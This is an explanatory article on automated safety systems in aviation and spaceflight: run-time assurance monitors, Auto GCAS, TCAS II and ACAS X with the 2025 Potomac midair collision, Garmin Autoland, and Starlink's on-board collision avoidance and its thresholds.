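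The proof that a vehicle will stay in its safe set applies to the modelled vehicle, which may differ from the real one. Suppose the real aircraft is heavier than the model assumes and its pull-up produces 30 m/s² instead of 40. If it starts the pull-up at 425 metres, it loses 167 metres and levels out at 258, well below the floor. Errors in the state estimate have a similar effect. If the aircraft is sinking at 105 metres per second when the computer estimates 100, it loses about 13 metres more than predicted during the pull-up. A monitor that shares a faulty sensor with the complex controller may not detect the danger.

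The Guardrails model treated the F-16 as a single point, left out wind and changes in airspeed, and assumed that the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was always zero. A monitor enforces only the limits its designers give it, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this.

Designers can allow for model errors by simulating a range of possible paths and requiring the worst one to stay within the limits. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses a related approach for a simple model of a flying vehicle. It proves that the backup controller can hold the vehicle in its backup set for every value of the uncertain parameters within a stated range. These parameters include how strongly the engines accelerate the vehicle. *Output Feedback Backup Control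 Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses errors in the state estimate. Both approaches depend on the real errors staying within the range the designers assumed, and a wider range makes the safe set smaller.

Late computation also uses up the margin. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up version showing changes from the 2017 edition, includes the earlier edition's breakdown of the delay. Designers add up the time needed to process the sensor data, reach a decision, start the backup and complete the manoeuvre. They have to use the longest delay that can occur, because a margin based on an average of 0.2 seconds would be too small for a cycle that takes a full second. In the dive, the extra 0.8 seconds would use up another 80 metres.

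A long simulation with many steps takes more time to run, but one with few steps can miss a hazard. An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second covers 100 metres in half a second, so checks at half-second intervals could miss a radio mast between two checked positions. Designers can use shorter steps or add a buffer large enough to cover the gaps.

Another option is to do most of the computing before the flight. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor, calibrated on simulated flights, that warns a test pilot of approaching danger without running simulations during the flight. The method provides a statistical limit on how often the monitor should be wrong, which holds only if real flights resemble the simulated ones.

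Limits can also conflict. Suppose a drone is descending towards rising ground, with another aircraft just above it. Pulling up avoids the ground and descending avoids the aircraft, so each monitor could find a safe backup even though no single manoeuvre avoids both. Guardrails deals with this by taking the smallest clearance from any limit along a single backup path, so the computer counts a state as safe only if one manoeuvre respects every limit. This prevents a conflict if the drone starts in a safe state and the limits do not change, but another aircraft may appear without warning and leave no safe manoeuvre.

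A backup can also be too cautious. If it pulled up as gently as the certified autopilots described earlier, it would have to act at 800 metres instead of 425. The guarantee would still hold, but the complex controller could no longer fly much of its normal mission. Guardrails also began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor. Frequent nuisance activations can reduce safety because operators may switch the system off.

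### Ranking several monitors

When no manoeuvre can satisfy every limit, the system needs a rule for choosing which limit to break. Designers can build a single program that considers all the hazards together and chooses a manoeuvre that avoids as many as possible, or they can keep a separate monitor for each hazard and rank the monitors. Hobbs and colleagues note that the integrated program can find better manoeuvres but costs more and takes longer to develop. Separate monitors are easier to verify and replace, but the part that chooses between them becomes harder to verify.

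NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center has developed the Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture, a system with separate monitors for different hazards. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog describe monitors for terrain, other aircraft, airspace boundaries and forced landings. Each monitor requests a manoeuvre and reports how serious the consequences of a violation would be. A component called the Moral Compass selects the request from the monitor reporting the most serious consequences. Its rules specify when safety takes priority over the mission, and when people on the ground take priority over the aircraft. For instance, if a drone is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, the system might avoid the ground first, even if the drone briefly crosses the boundary.

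ASTM's standard grew partly out of this work. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the standard allows several monitors and backup controllers but requires the monitors to send the switch one unambiguous selection. The designer decides how to make that selection, a problem that they say needs more research.

NASA's Langley Research Center has flight-tested a way to rank responses to hazards by urgency, using an eight-rotor drone with an ordinary commercial autopilot. A separate computer monitored several hazards and sent the autopilot the most urgent response (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*).

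| Hazard | Response | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Poor satellite navigation, or less than 200 seconds of battery left | Land immediately | 1 |
| Loss of the pilot's radio link | Fly to an assigned site and land | 2 |
| Obstacle within 50 feet (15 metres) | Hover and wait for the pilot | 3 |

For a possible loss of control, the computer also estimated where the drone would fall and how likely it was to injure someone. It then recommended landing immediately, landing at the assigned site or taking no action, depending on the combined risk. Another program checked that the autopilot could carry out each command before passing it on. For example, it would block a command to hover if the drone lacked reliable navigation.

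The team first made 61 flights in which the computer only recorded what it would have done. In another 54 flights, between July 2022 and October 2023, the computer sent its commands to the autopilot. The buildings and crowds were virtual. After each intervention, the pilot flew the drone past the hazard and restarted the automatic flight. The tests could therefore show that the software followed the ranking, but not whether the ranking would protect people in a real city.

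A fixed ranking can lead to bad decisions. If a drone has 190 seconds of battery left and its assigned landing site is 60 seconds away, the battery rule still makes it land immediately, even over a busy street. The computer had a map of where people were, but used it only to assess a loss of control. Applying the map to the battery rule as well might avoid such a landing, but engineers would then have to verify both the map and the estimate of remaining flight time, because the rule would depend on their accuracy.

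## Aircraft systems that take over to prevent a crash

Several kinds of aircraft already carry a monitor that can start an emergency manoeuvre. Auto GCAS pulls a fighter away from the ground, TCAS II gives airline pilots instructions for avoiding another aircraft, and Garmin Autoland lands a small aircraft when its pilot cannot. They take very different amounts of control from the pilot, but all three are useful only if they rarely intervene without cause.

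### How Auto GCAS recovers a fighter

Auto GCAS stops pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. These accidents can happen when pilots black out in hard turns, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate too long on a target, and a warning doesn't help a pilot who can't act on it.

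Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, and it entered service on the F-16 in late 2014. It works in these steps:

1. The computer takes the aircraft's position, speed and orientation from the navigation system.
2. It predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now.
3. It compares this path with ground heights from a terrain database on board, and adds a safety buffer.
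4. When the path is about to touch the buffer, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
5. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the pilot gets control back. The pilot can also override the recovery while it is under way.

Suppose a fighter is banked at 90 degrees and sinking at 150 metres per second. If it needs one second to roll level, it falls 150 metres in that time. A 5 g pull then gives a net upward acceleration of about 40 m/s², so stopping the descent takes another 281 metres. The recovery must therefore begin at least 431 metres plus the buffer above the ground. If the wings were already level, it could begin at 281 metres plus the buffer. The computer must also check the ground along the whole path, because a recovery that clears a valley floor may still hit the ridge beyond it.

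### Why preventing the collision comes last

The designers of Auto GCAS gave it three priorities, in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which documents an effort to build open-source versions of the system, explains this order.

"Do no harm" means that the system switches itself off when its data is unreliable. If the sensors wrongly show an upside-down aircraft as upright, a pull-up will fly it into the ground. Even rare errors like this could raise the risk ratio above 1.

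"Do not interfere" means the system stays passive until a collision is imminent. Fighter pilots dive at targets and fly low through valleys as part of their job. If the system kept pulling them out of these maneuvers, they would turn it off and lose its protection. The FAA VAIL Project adds that an unexpected pull-up can distract or disorient a pilot.

This order of priorities prevents some rescues. A system that put collision prevention first would act earlier, even on doubtful data, and might save a few pilots whom Auto GCAS cannot.

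### Aircraft saved and lost

The system has saved at least 13 airmen and 12 F-16s, according to the latest count. Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, gave these figures at a conference, as reported in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2 December 2026). The count comes from the manufacturer, and each save rests on a judgement that the pilot would not have recovered alone. In some cases there is little doubt, as with the unconscious student whose F-16 pulled itself out of a dive in 2016. The first save came within months of the system's introduction, when it recovered an F-16 from a steep strafing attack "at the very last possible second", an official told Air & Space Forces Magazine.

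The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions in the F-16. Fatal crashes have continued since 2014, though the aircraft involved may not have had a working system. In December 2020, an Air National Guard F-16C crashed at night in a Michigan forest. According to Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha*, the pilot lost satellite navigation data shortly after take-off and decided to realign the navigation system in flight.

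That crash seems to conflict with the FAA VAIL Project's statement that the F-16 had no such accident in the eight years after the system was installed, but this aircraft may not have had the system yet. Lockheed Martin expected the Guard's older F-16s to receive it in 2020. Even if it had been installed, it might not have prevented the crash, because the computer should switch itself off when it lacks a reliable position and orientation.

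Retrofitting Auto GCAS takes years, and pilots die in crashes before the work is finished. A Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, before Taiwan's fleet had the system. According to the Liberty Times (自由時報) report *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), those aircraft have analogue flight-control computers, which engineers must first replace with partly digital ones. Taiwan had planned to finish the work in 2026 but now expects to finish at the end of 2028. Israel is about to fit Auto GCAS to its F-16s, and Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy will install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

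### Why airliners do not have it

Airliners cannot pull up as hard as a fighter with Auto GCAS. Design rules require their structure to withstand only 2.5 g in service, half of what Auto GCAS pulls, and some passengers will not be wearing seat belts. An airliner's gentler pull-up therefore has to begin earlier, when it is less certain that the crew needs help.

Large transports and light aircraft also climb poorly compared with fighters. The FAA VAIL Project's design for them therefore has at least three escape manoeuvres: a straight climb, a climbing turn to the left and a climbing turn to the right. Suppose a light aircraft flying at 70 metres per second approaches a ridge 200 metres above it. If it climbs at 5 metres per second, it needs 40 seconds to clear the ridge and must start 2.8 kilometres away. It could turn away within about 500 metres by banking at 45 degrees. With all three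 manoeuvres available, the computer can wait until the last one is about to become impossible, which avoids many unnecessary interventions.

Because an airliner has to approach the ground to land, the software would need to distinguish a normal approach from one that would end in a crash, using a database that includes each runway and the obstacles around it. The benefit would also be smaller, because terrain warnings have already made these accidents rare among airliners.

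### How TCAS II issues advisories

TCAS II usually leaves the flying to the pilot. About once a second, it sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft. The replies give each aircraft's height, and their timing gives its distance. From successive replies the computer calculates how fast the distance is shrinking and estimates the time to the closest approach:

time = distance / closing speed.

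Two airliners 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 36 seconds before they could collide. TCAS II also uses a minimum distance, because dividing distance by closing speed can give a long time even when two aircraft drifting together slowly are dangerously close.

The first alert is a traffic advisory, a spoken "Traffic, traffic" and a symbol on the display that help the pilot look for the other aircraft. If the threat grows, the system issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "Climb, climb". The computer selects this instruction by predicting how much separation a climb and a descent would each produce if the pilot responds normally. Where possible, it chooses a direction in which the two aircraft do not cross altitudes, and the weakest manoeuvre that gives enough separation. If both aircraft have TCAS II, their computers exchange messages so that one climbs while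 the other descends. Pilots have to follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the air traffic controller, a rule that regulators reinforced after the 2002 Überlingen collision.

On most airliners, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the collision-avoidance advisory by hand. Airbus offers an autopilot mode that follows the advisory automatically, first approved for the A380 in 2009. It is standard on the A350 and optional on the A320 and A330 families. The mode removes the late and weak pilot responses that are common in European radar data, and the crew can still disconnect the autopilot. For military aircraft, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes a companion to Auto GCAS that avoids other aircraft. Lockheed Martin calls the combination the first fully automatic system of its kind.

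### The ACAS X table

TCAS II follows rules that engineers wrote and adjusted by hand over decades. ACAS X replaces these rules with its precomputed table. Engineers calculate the table by dynamic programming, a method that solves a sequence of decisions by working backward from the last one.

In the airliner version, each entry describes a situation *s* by the difference in height between the aircraft, their two vertical speeds, the time until they are closest and the advisory already in force. Engineers assign a very large cost to a near collision and smaller costs to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. If *a* is an advisory, or no advisory at all, its expected cost is

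*C*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *C*\*(*s*′).

Here *c* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability that the encounter will be in situation *s*′ one second later, and *C*\*(*s*′) is the cost of the best choice available then. The sum covers every possible next situation. At the moment of closest approach, no decisions remain, so the cost is known. The program uses that cost to calculate the costs one second earlier, then two seconds earlier, and so on until the table is complete.

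Suppose the table is based on a penalty of 1,000 points for a collision and 10 for an advisory. Issuing an advisory now leaves a 0.2% risk of collision, so the expected penalty is 10 + 2 = 12 points. If the computer waits one second, the other aircraft may level off, and then no advisory is necessary. If it does not level off, an advisory at that point leaves a 1% risk, and the expected penalty is 10 + 10 = 20 points. The expected penalty for waiting is therefore 20 points multiplied by the probability that the other aircraft does not level off. The computer should issue the advisory now if that probability is above 60%. If the designers raise the penalty for an advisory to 30 points, the threshold rises to 80%, so the system issues fewer unnecessary advisories but allows a higher risk of collision.

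In flight, the computer cannot determine the exact situation because its measurements contain errors. It looks up several nearby entries, weights them by how likely each one is, and selects the advisory with the lowest average penalty.

These algorithms calculate advisories from a model of how aircraft behave, which engineers can build and tune using recorded flights. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes the algorithms as based on machine learning, which is misleading if it suggests a neural network trained on examples.

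The same report cites FAA simulations of real encounters in which the airliner version, ACAS Xa, improved safety by 20% and cut alerts by 65% compared with TCAS II. No airline was using ACAS Xa when the NTSB completed its report in January 2026, although the standard dates from 2018. European regulators accepted it only in March 2025, and no rule requires airlines to replace TCAS II.

### The 2025 Washington collision

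On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operating as American Airlines flight 5342 collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The jet was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. It had a collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, but the helicopter had none. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last half-minute before the collision from radar data and flight recorders.

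| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 seconds | An alert sounds in the control tower |
| 20 seconds | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they can see the jet. At about the same time, TCAS II in the jet announces "Traffic, traffic" |
| 17 seconds | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but a pilot in the helicopter presses the transmit switch and blocks most of the message |
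| 15 seconds | The helicopter crew reports an aircraft in sight |
| 6 seconds | The jet levels its wings for landing at 341 feet |
| 1 second | The jet's crew pulls up |

The jet never received an instruction to climb because TCAS II suppresses all resolution advisories below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending and below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. The jet was at 448 feet when the traffic advisory sounded. The airline had trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and this crew was busy turning towards the runway.

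In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) reports the board's conclusion that TCAS II worked as designed but was ineffective because of these limits. The board thought the crew would probably have followed a resolution advisory, which might have prevented the collision.

Engineers set the limits because aircraft waiting on the ground were triggering advisories in aircraft about to land. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so software could now ignore many of these aircraft. According to the NTSB, nobody adjusted the limits when that became possible. An instruction to descend would still be dangerous near the ground, but an instruction to climb would usually just lead to another landing attempt.

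Investigators simulated the accident with newer equipment. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, presents the main results:

- ACAS Xa with its present limits would have given a traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier but no resolution advisory.
- ACAS Xa with resolution advisories allowed down to 300 feet would have cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90%.
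- A version for helicopters, still under development, would have cut the risk by more than 50% if the helicopter had carried it, with no change to the jet's TCAS II.

The 90% result depends on the crew obeying promptly, which pilots often fail to do. The jet was also only just above the 300-foot limit, at 313 feet, when its crew finally pulled up, so a similar conflict slightly closer to the runway would have fallen below the limit.

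The NTSB recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new and existing airliners and study whether the limits can be safely lowered. A bill in Congress would order such a study, but the NTSB judged that the bill did not fully implement its recommendations.

A different TCAS II setting might have prevented the collision, but the danger began with the airspace. A helicopter following its published route at the recommended maximum height could pass about 75 feet below a jet landing on that runway. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision to failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army.

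### How Garmin Autoland lands an aircraft

Garmin Autoland takes over the rest of the flight. The FAA first approved it in 2020, for a single-engine turboprop. A passenger can start it with a button in the cabin or cockpit. It can also start by itself if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure, since a person breathing the thin air at 23,000 feet has only minutes of useful consciousness.

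The computer then selects an airport. It rules out those beyond the aircraft's fuel range and those whose runways are too short, and compares the rest by distance, weather, wind and terrain. It may choose a farther airport over the nearest one because of a longer runway or a weaker crosswind. The airport also needs a published satellite-guided approach that gives the autopilot a direction and a descent path.

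On the way, the system steers around high ground and bad weather. It sets the transponder to the emergency code, and a synthetic voice reports by radio what the aircraft will do so that controllers can move other aircraft out of the way. Screens show the passengers what is happening. If the aircraft arrives too high, it circles to descend. The system then slows the aircraft, lowers the flaps and landing gear, and follows the approach. Close to the runway, a radio altimeter measures the remaining height so that the autopilot can raise the nose at the right moment. After touchdown, the system brakes, keeps the aircraft on the centreline and shuts down the engines. A pilot can take back control by disconnecting the autopilot.

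Garmin's Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at about 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Daleo, in *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*, reports the operator's account that the system activated by itself when the cabin pressure fell too low. The pilots put on oxygen masks and, although both were conscious, left the system in control because conditions were complex. It landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, and nobody was hurt. King Air Magazine reports that the owner had added Autoland to the 1984 aircraft ten months earlier.

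This landing showed that the system can complete a real emergency flight in an old aircraft fitted with new equipment. It was a weaker test of how the system chooses an airport, because the aircraft landed at the flight's destination, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. The people on board also did not depend entirely on the system, since the pilots were watching and could have taken over.

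The incident also showed that Autoland cannot directly detect whether a pilot is incapacitated. It detects a loss of pressure or a lack of response and infers that the pilot may need help. In this case, the synthetic voice wrongly announced that the pilot was incapacitated, but the inference was prudent.

More aircraft are getting the system, including the single-engine Epic E1000 AX in September 2026.

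### The nuisance trade-off

The three systems reduce nuisance activations in different ways, partly because they have different amounts of time.

| | Auto GCAS | TCAS II | Garmin Autoland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The predicted recovery path is about to touch a buffer above the ground | Another aircraft is near in height and typically 15 to 35 seconds from its closest approach | Someone presses a button, the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure |
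| Authority | Flies the aircraft for a few seconds | Instructs the pilot, or the autopilot on some Airbus aircraft | Flies the aircraft until it stops on the runway |
| Override | The pilot can interrupt the recovery | The pilot can decline to follow, although procedures require a response | The pilot can disconnect the autopilot |
| Main protection against nuisance activations | Waits until the last moment and switches off if its data are doubtful | Issues no resolution advisories near the ground | Gives a conscious pilot the chance to cancel |

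Nuisance activations are hard to avoid because real emergencies are rare. Homendy reports that between October 2021 and December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters near the Washington airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. That is roughly 15,000 encounters before the collision. Software that correctly dismissed 99% of them would still have raised about 150 unnecessary alerts, or four a month.

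The alert in the control tower, which is separate from TCAS II, performed much worse. Homendy cites research estimating that 81–87% of such alerts are nuisances. In the half-hour before the collision, the tower's alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions. He reacted about six seconds after the final alert began, although frequent false alerts can teach people to ignore real ones. The alert looked and sounded the same for every level of danger, so he could not judge from it how urgent this conflict was.

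A nuisance alert can also be evidence of a different hazard. Controllers and pilots around Washington had grown used to close encounters because they nearly always ended well. Those encounters showed that the helicopter route passed too close to landing aircraft, but the FAA did not recognise the risk even though it had the data. A system can suppress an unwanted alert in the cockpit and still record it, so that safety staff can count the suppressed alerts and look for places where they cluster.

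Designers can also reduce unnecessary alerts and takeovers without allowing more collisions, in ways that depend on the aircraft. A fighter can pull up at 5 g, so Auto GCAS can wait until there is little doubt about the danger. An airliner cannot pull up that hard, so its systems need better predictions. ACAS X improves its predictions partly by using the position and velocity that other aircraft broadcast, which show where they are heading more precisely than TCAS II's measurements do. Autoland usually has minutes to spare, so it can prompt the pilot before taking over.

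## Collision avoidance by satellite fleets

Satellites can make far more unnecessary manoeuvres than aircraft can, since each one usually uses only a little fuel. SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which provide internet access from low orbit, made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, according to a report SpaceX (2026) filed with the US communications regulator in July. That is about one every 76 seconds. A person would usually have time to review any one of these, but not all of them.

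### Screening

US radars and telescopes track objects larger than about 10 centimetres in low orbit. In 2009, an active satellite, Iridium 33, and a dead one, Cosmos 2251, collided. The US military then extended its collision checks to every operational satellite.

NASA's handbook for satellite operators (2026) describes the routine for predicting close approaches. An operator sends in the path it expects each satellite to follow over the next seven days, including planned manoeuvres. Every eight hours, a Space Force squadron runs software that moves an imaginary volume along that path and lists every catalogued object that enters it. The operator then receives a message about each listed object, with the predicted positions of the satellite and the object at their closest approach and the uncertainty in those positions.

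The volume screened around a satellite is far larger than the satellite, so most objects that enter it are harmless. The operator has to identify the risky close approaches and plan manoeuvres to avoid them. It should then submit the new path for screening, because avoiding one object can bring the satellite close to another.

### Collision probability

Two satellites predicted to pass 500 metres apart are safe if the prediction is accurate to 50 metres, but they might collide if it is accurate only to 350 metres. Operators therefore calculate the probability of a collision from the predicted miss distance, the size of the objects and the uncertainty in their positions.

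Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, explain the standard calculation. It uses a plane at right angles to the objects' relative motion at closest approach. The possible positions of one object relative to the other form a cloud in this plane, dense around the predicted position and thinner further out. The collision probability is the share of the cloud inside a circle whose radius is the combined radius of the two objects. If the cloud is round and much wider than the circle, the probability is roughly

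*P* = (*R*²/2*σ*²) × *e*^(−*d*²/2*σ*²),

where *R* is the combined radius, *d* the predicted miss distance and *σ* the standard deviation of the relative position in each direction. Suppose *R* is 10 metres and *d* is 500 metres.

| Uncertainty, *σ* | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 2 in 100 million |
| 350 m | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 m | 4 in 100,000 |
| 5,000 m | 2 in a million |

With an uncertainty of 100 metres, the satellites will almost certainly miss. At 350 metres, the probability of a collision is above 1 in 10,000, the level at which most operators manoeuvre. At 5,000 metres the probability is far lower, but only because the satellites' possible positions are spread over a much larger area. Engineers call this dilution. Hejduk, Snow and Newman compare it to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not side by side, but nobody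 has checked where they are.

About a week before a typical conjunction, the predicted positions of the two objects are very uncertain and the estimated probability of collision is low. As new tracking data reduce the uncertainty, the probability rises to a peak. In nearly every case it then drops sharply, because the data show that the objects will miss each other.

Researchers disagree about how to treat a low collision probability that rests on poor data. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (2025) warns that it can give a false sense of safety and proposes estimating the miss distance directly. Hejduk, Snow and Newman would treat it like any other probability. They want evidence of danger before a satellite moves, because a manoeuvre interrupts the satellite's work and carries its own risks, such as a stuck thruster. Their argument is strongest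 for a single science satellite and weaker for a fleet that can manoeuvre with little disruption or risk.

### How a Starlink satellite decides to move

Starlink satellites make the decision on board. Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, a paper by NASA, SpaceX and others, set out the process as it worked in 2023:

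1. SpaceX requests an unusually large screening volume and uploads the resulting messages to the satellite. They cover objects that the satellite would approach only if it manoeuvred, as well as those near its present path.
2. About every ten minutes, the onboard computer recalculates the satellite's position and predicts its path for the next 48 hours.
3. If the satellite is going to drift out of its assigned place in the fleet, the computer plans a manoeuvre to keep it there.
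4. The computer checks the resulting path against the uploaded objects. If a collision probability is too high, it changes the path and checks again until it finds an acceptable one.
5. The satellite sends its plan to the ground, and SpaceX publishes the predicted path for other operators.

For a satellite in its working orbit, the computer freezes the plan for the next 12 hours, and only the collision-avoidance software can change it. No person approves individual manoeuvres. The process needs no machine learning, since engineers can write down each step as a calculation.

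SpaceX has since added its own tracking system, Stargaze. According to the company's announcement, *Stargaze*, nearly 30,000 star trackers on its satellites detect passing objects about 30 million times a day, and the system delivers screening results within minutes. In late 2025 a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from another operator's satellite. Five hours before the closest approach, the other satellite made an unannounced manoeuvre that cut the expected distance to about 60 metres. Stargaze detected the change, and the Starlink satellite responded within an hour. Breaking Defense's *SpaceX unveils ‘Stargaze’ space tracking system* (2026) reports a scare involving a Chinese satellite in December 2025, which may be the same event.

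Five hours is long enough for an engineer on duty to approve one manoeuvre, although SpaceX argues that requiring human approval might have prevented the response. Screening every eight hours would have been a bigger obstacle, because the warning could have arrived after the satellites had passed each other.

### Choosing the threshold

A Starlink satellite moves when the collision probability exceeds 3 in 10 million, and SpaceX also applies separate limits on miss distance. The usual threshold is 1 in 10,000, more than 300 times higher. When the collision probability of a close approach exceeds that threshold, NASA advises operators to reduce it to about 3 in a million, which would still be high enough for a Starlink satellite to move.

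The low threshold gives some protection against dilution. In the example above, a Starlink satellite would move in every case except the first, and the uncertainty would have to exceed about 13 kilometres before dilution brought the calculated collision probability below the threshold.

This threshold leads to many unnecessary manoeuvres. If all 207,152 conjunctions had been exactly at the threshold, ignoring them would have led to an average of 0.06 collisions in six months, or about one every eight years. The real rate would be higher, because some conjunctions were well above the threshold, but nearly all the manoeuvres avoided objects that would have missed anyway. Each manoeuvre uses fuel, which shortens the satellite's life. It also changes a path that other operators may have used in their own plans.

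Operators can save fuel by moving a satellite early. If a satellite speeds up by one centimetre per second, its orbit becomes slightly longer, and after a day it is about 2.6 kilometres behind where it would have been. With only six hours' notice, it needs four times the change in speed to shift the same distance. But most conjunctions fall below the threshold as tracking improves, so an operator that waits can often avoid the manoeuvre.

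The threshold also affects what outsiders can learn from SpaceX's totals. The first two figures below come from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025), and the third comes from Bela's *The Chinese satellites SpaceX says were on collision course with Starlink*.

| Six months ending | Starlink avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
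| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

Starlink's manoeuvre count nearly tripled in the first half of 2025, but de Selding, in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, notes that SpaceX lowered the collision probability at which its satellites manoeuvre in the same period. A lower threshold can greatly increase the number of manoeuvres even if traffic stays the same. Suppose the position uncertainty is 300 metres and the combined radius of the two objects is 10 metres. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, a satellite moves if the predicted miss is less than about 560 metres. With a threshold of 3 in 10 million, it moves if the miss is less than about 1,160 metres. That covers an area more than four times as large, so the satellite would manoeuvre roughly four times as often.

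The effect depends on the uncertainty in each conjunction, so outsiders cannot easily subtract it from the totals. The fleet has also been growing, and Wall reports in *SpaceX Plans Starlink Orbital Changes* that the company planned to move about 4,400 satellites to a lower altitude during 2026. SpaceX could make the trend clearer by also reporting how many conjunctions exceeded a fixed collision probability, such as 1 in 10,000.

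### When both satellites can move

Unlike debris, active satellites can manoeuvre, so two operators who respond to the same conjunction without consulting each other may put their satellites on a collision course. Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues, in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, note that no broadly accepted rules determine who should respond. Operators often settle it by telephone or email.

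NASA and SpaceX have agreed that SpaceX's satellites will always be the ones to move to avoid a collision. In return, NASA announces its manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and keeps to the announced path. This works between a large automated fleet and a small number of conventional satellites, but it would be hard to extend to several large fleets that all want to change their plans at short notice.

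When another operator's satellite crosses the altitudes where Starlink flies, SpaceX usually agrees to divide responsibility for avoiding a collision by time. The other operator acts early, and SpaceX takes over closer to the encounter. If the other operator's satellite does not move far enough, or at all, the Starlink satellite still has a chance to move. The two sides do not need to contact each other about every conjunction. Outside such agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the six months.

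Both arrangements depend on accurate shared paths. SpaceX complains that some operators publish nothing for long periods or announce manoeuvres too late for screening. It also says that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither paths nor contact details. Some published paths are physically implausible, and for others the operator understates the uncertainty, which can be worse than sharing nothing. In the earlier example, if an operator reported an uncertainty of 100 metres when it was really 350 metres, the calculated collision probability would be about 8,000 times too low.

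SpaceX also lists the objects that caused the most manoeuvres. Five of the top ten were Chinese satellites and four belonged to the imaging company Satellogic. Together, the ten caused less than 7% of all the manoeuvres. A satellite that regularly crosses Starlink's orbits will meet many Starlink satellites, so a high count does not prove that its operator behaved badly. Bela reports that the Chinese and US sides have each complained about the other's fleets.

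In 22 cases, SpaceX's satellites did not reduce the risk as intended. The causes it gives suggest that better cooperation between operators would solve only part of the problem:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking, mostly of objects that do not manoeuvre | 12 |
| Newly launched satellites without adequate screening or predictions | 5 |
| Outage of the website that distributes conjunction messages | 3 |
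| Missing or inaccurate path from the operator of a manoeuvring satellite | 2 |

### Starling's coordination tests

Two automated fleets in the same region are the hardest case, because each may change its plans within hours. A planned path submitted slightly too late for one military screening has to wait for the next, so NASA tells operators of automated satellites to allow 16 hours. Hejduk, Miller and colleagues concluded that the problem was "simply not resolvable" under the existing system.

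NASA and SpaceX designed a service, which SpaceX built, to screen a satellite's new path against those of other participants in less than a minute. Engineers could test it with NASA's Starling satellites, which plan their own manoeuvres and fly near Starlink's highest orbits. The service lists each risky close approach on a shared board, where either operator can claim responsibility for moving. The other operator should then keep to its published path. An operator can also refuse to move, for example because its satellite has no working engine, so that the other operator knows it needs to act.

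The team first considered having the service reject any path that created a dangerous conjunction. But this would have put the burden of moving on whichever operator submitted a path next, penalising those that updated their predictions most often. The service also could not reject the path of a dead satellite.

The team also decided against a central authority that would assign responsibility. Newman and Hejduk (2024), in *Automating Maneuvers*, explain that several countries are building their own traffic centres and are unlikely to agree on one set of rules. The board instead keeps a record that regulators can check afterwards. The record makes it easier to identify an operator that never moves its satellites, but nobody can force that operator to act during a conjunction.

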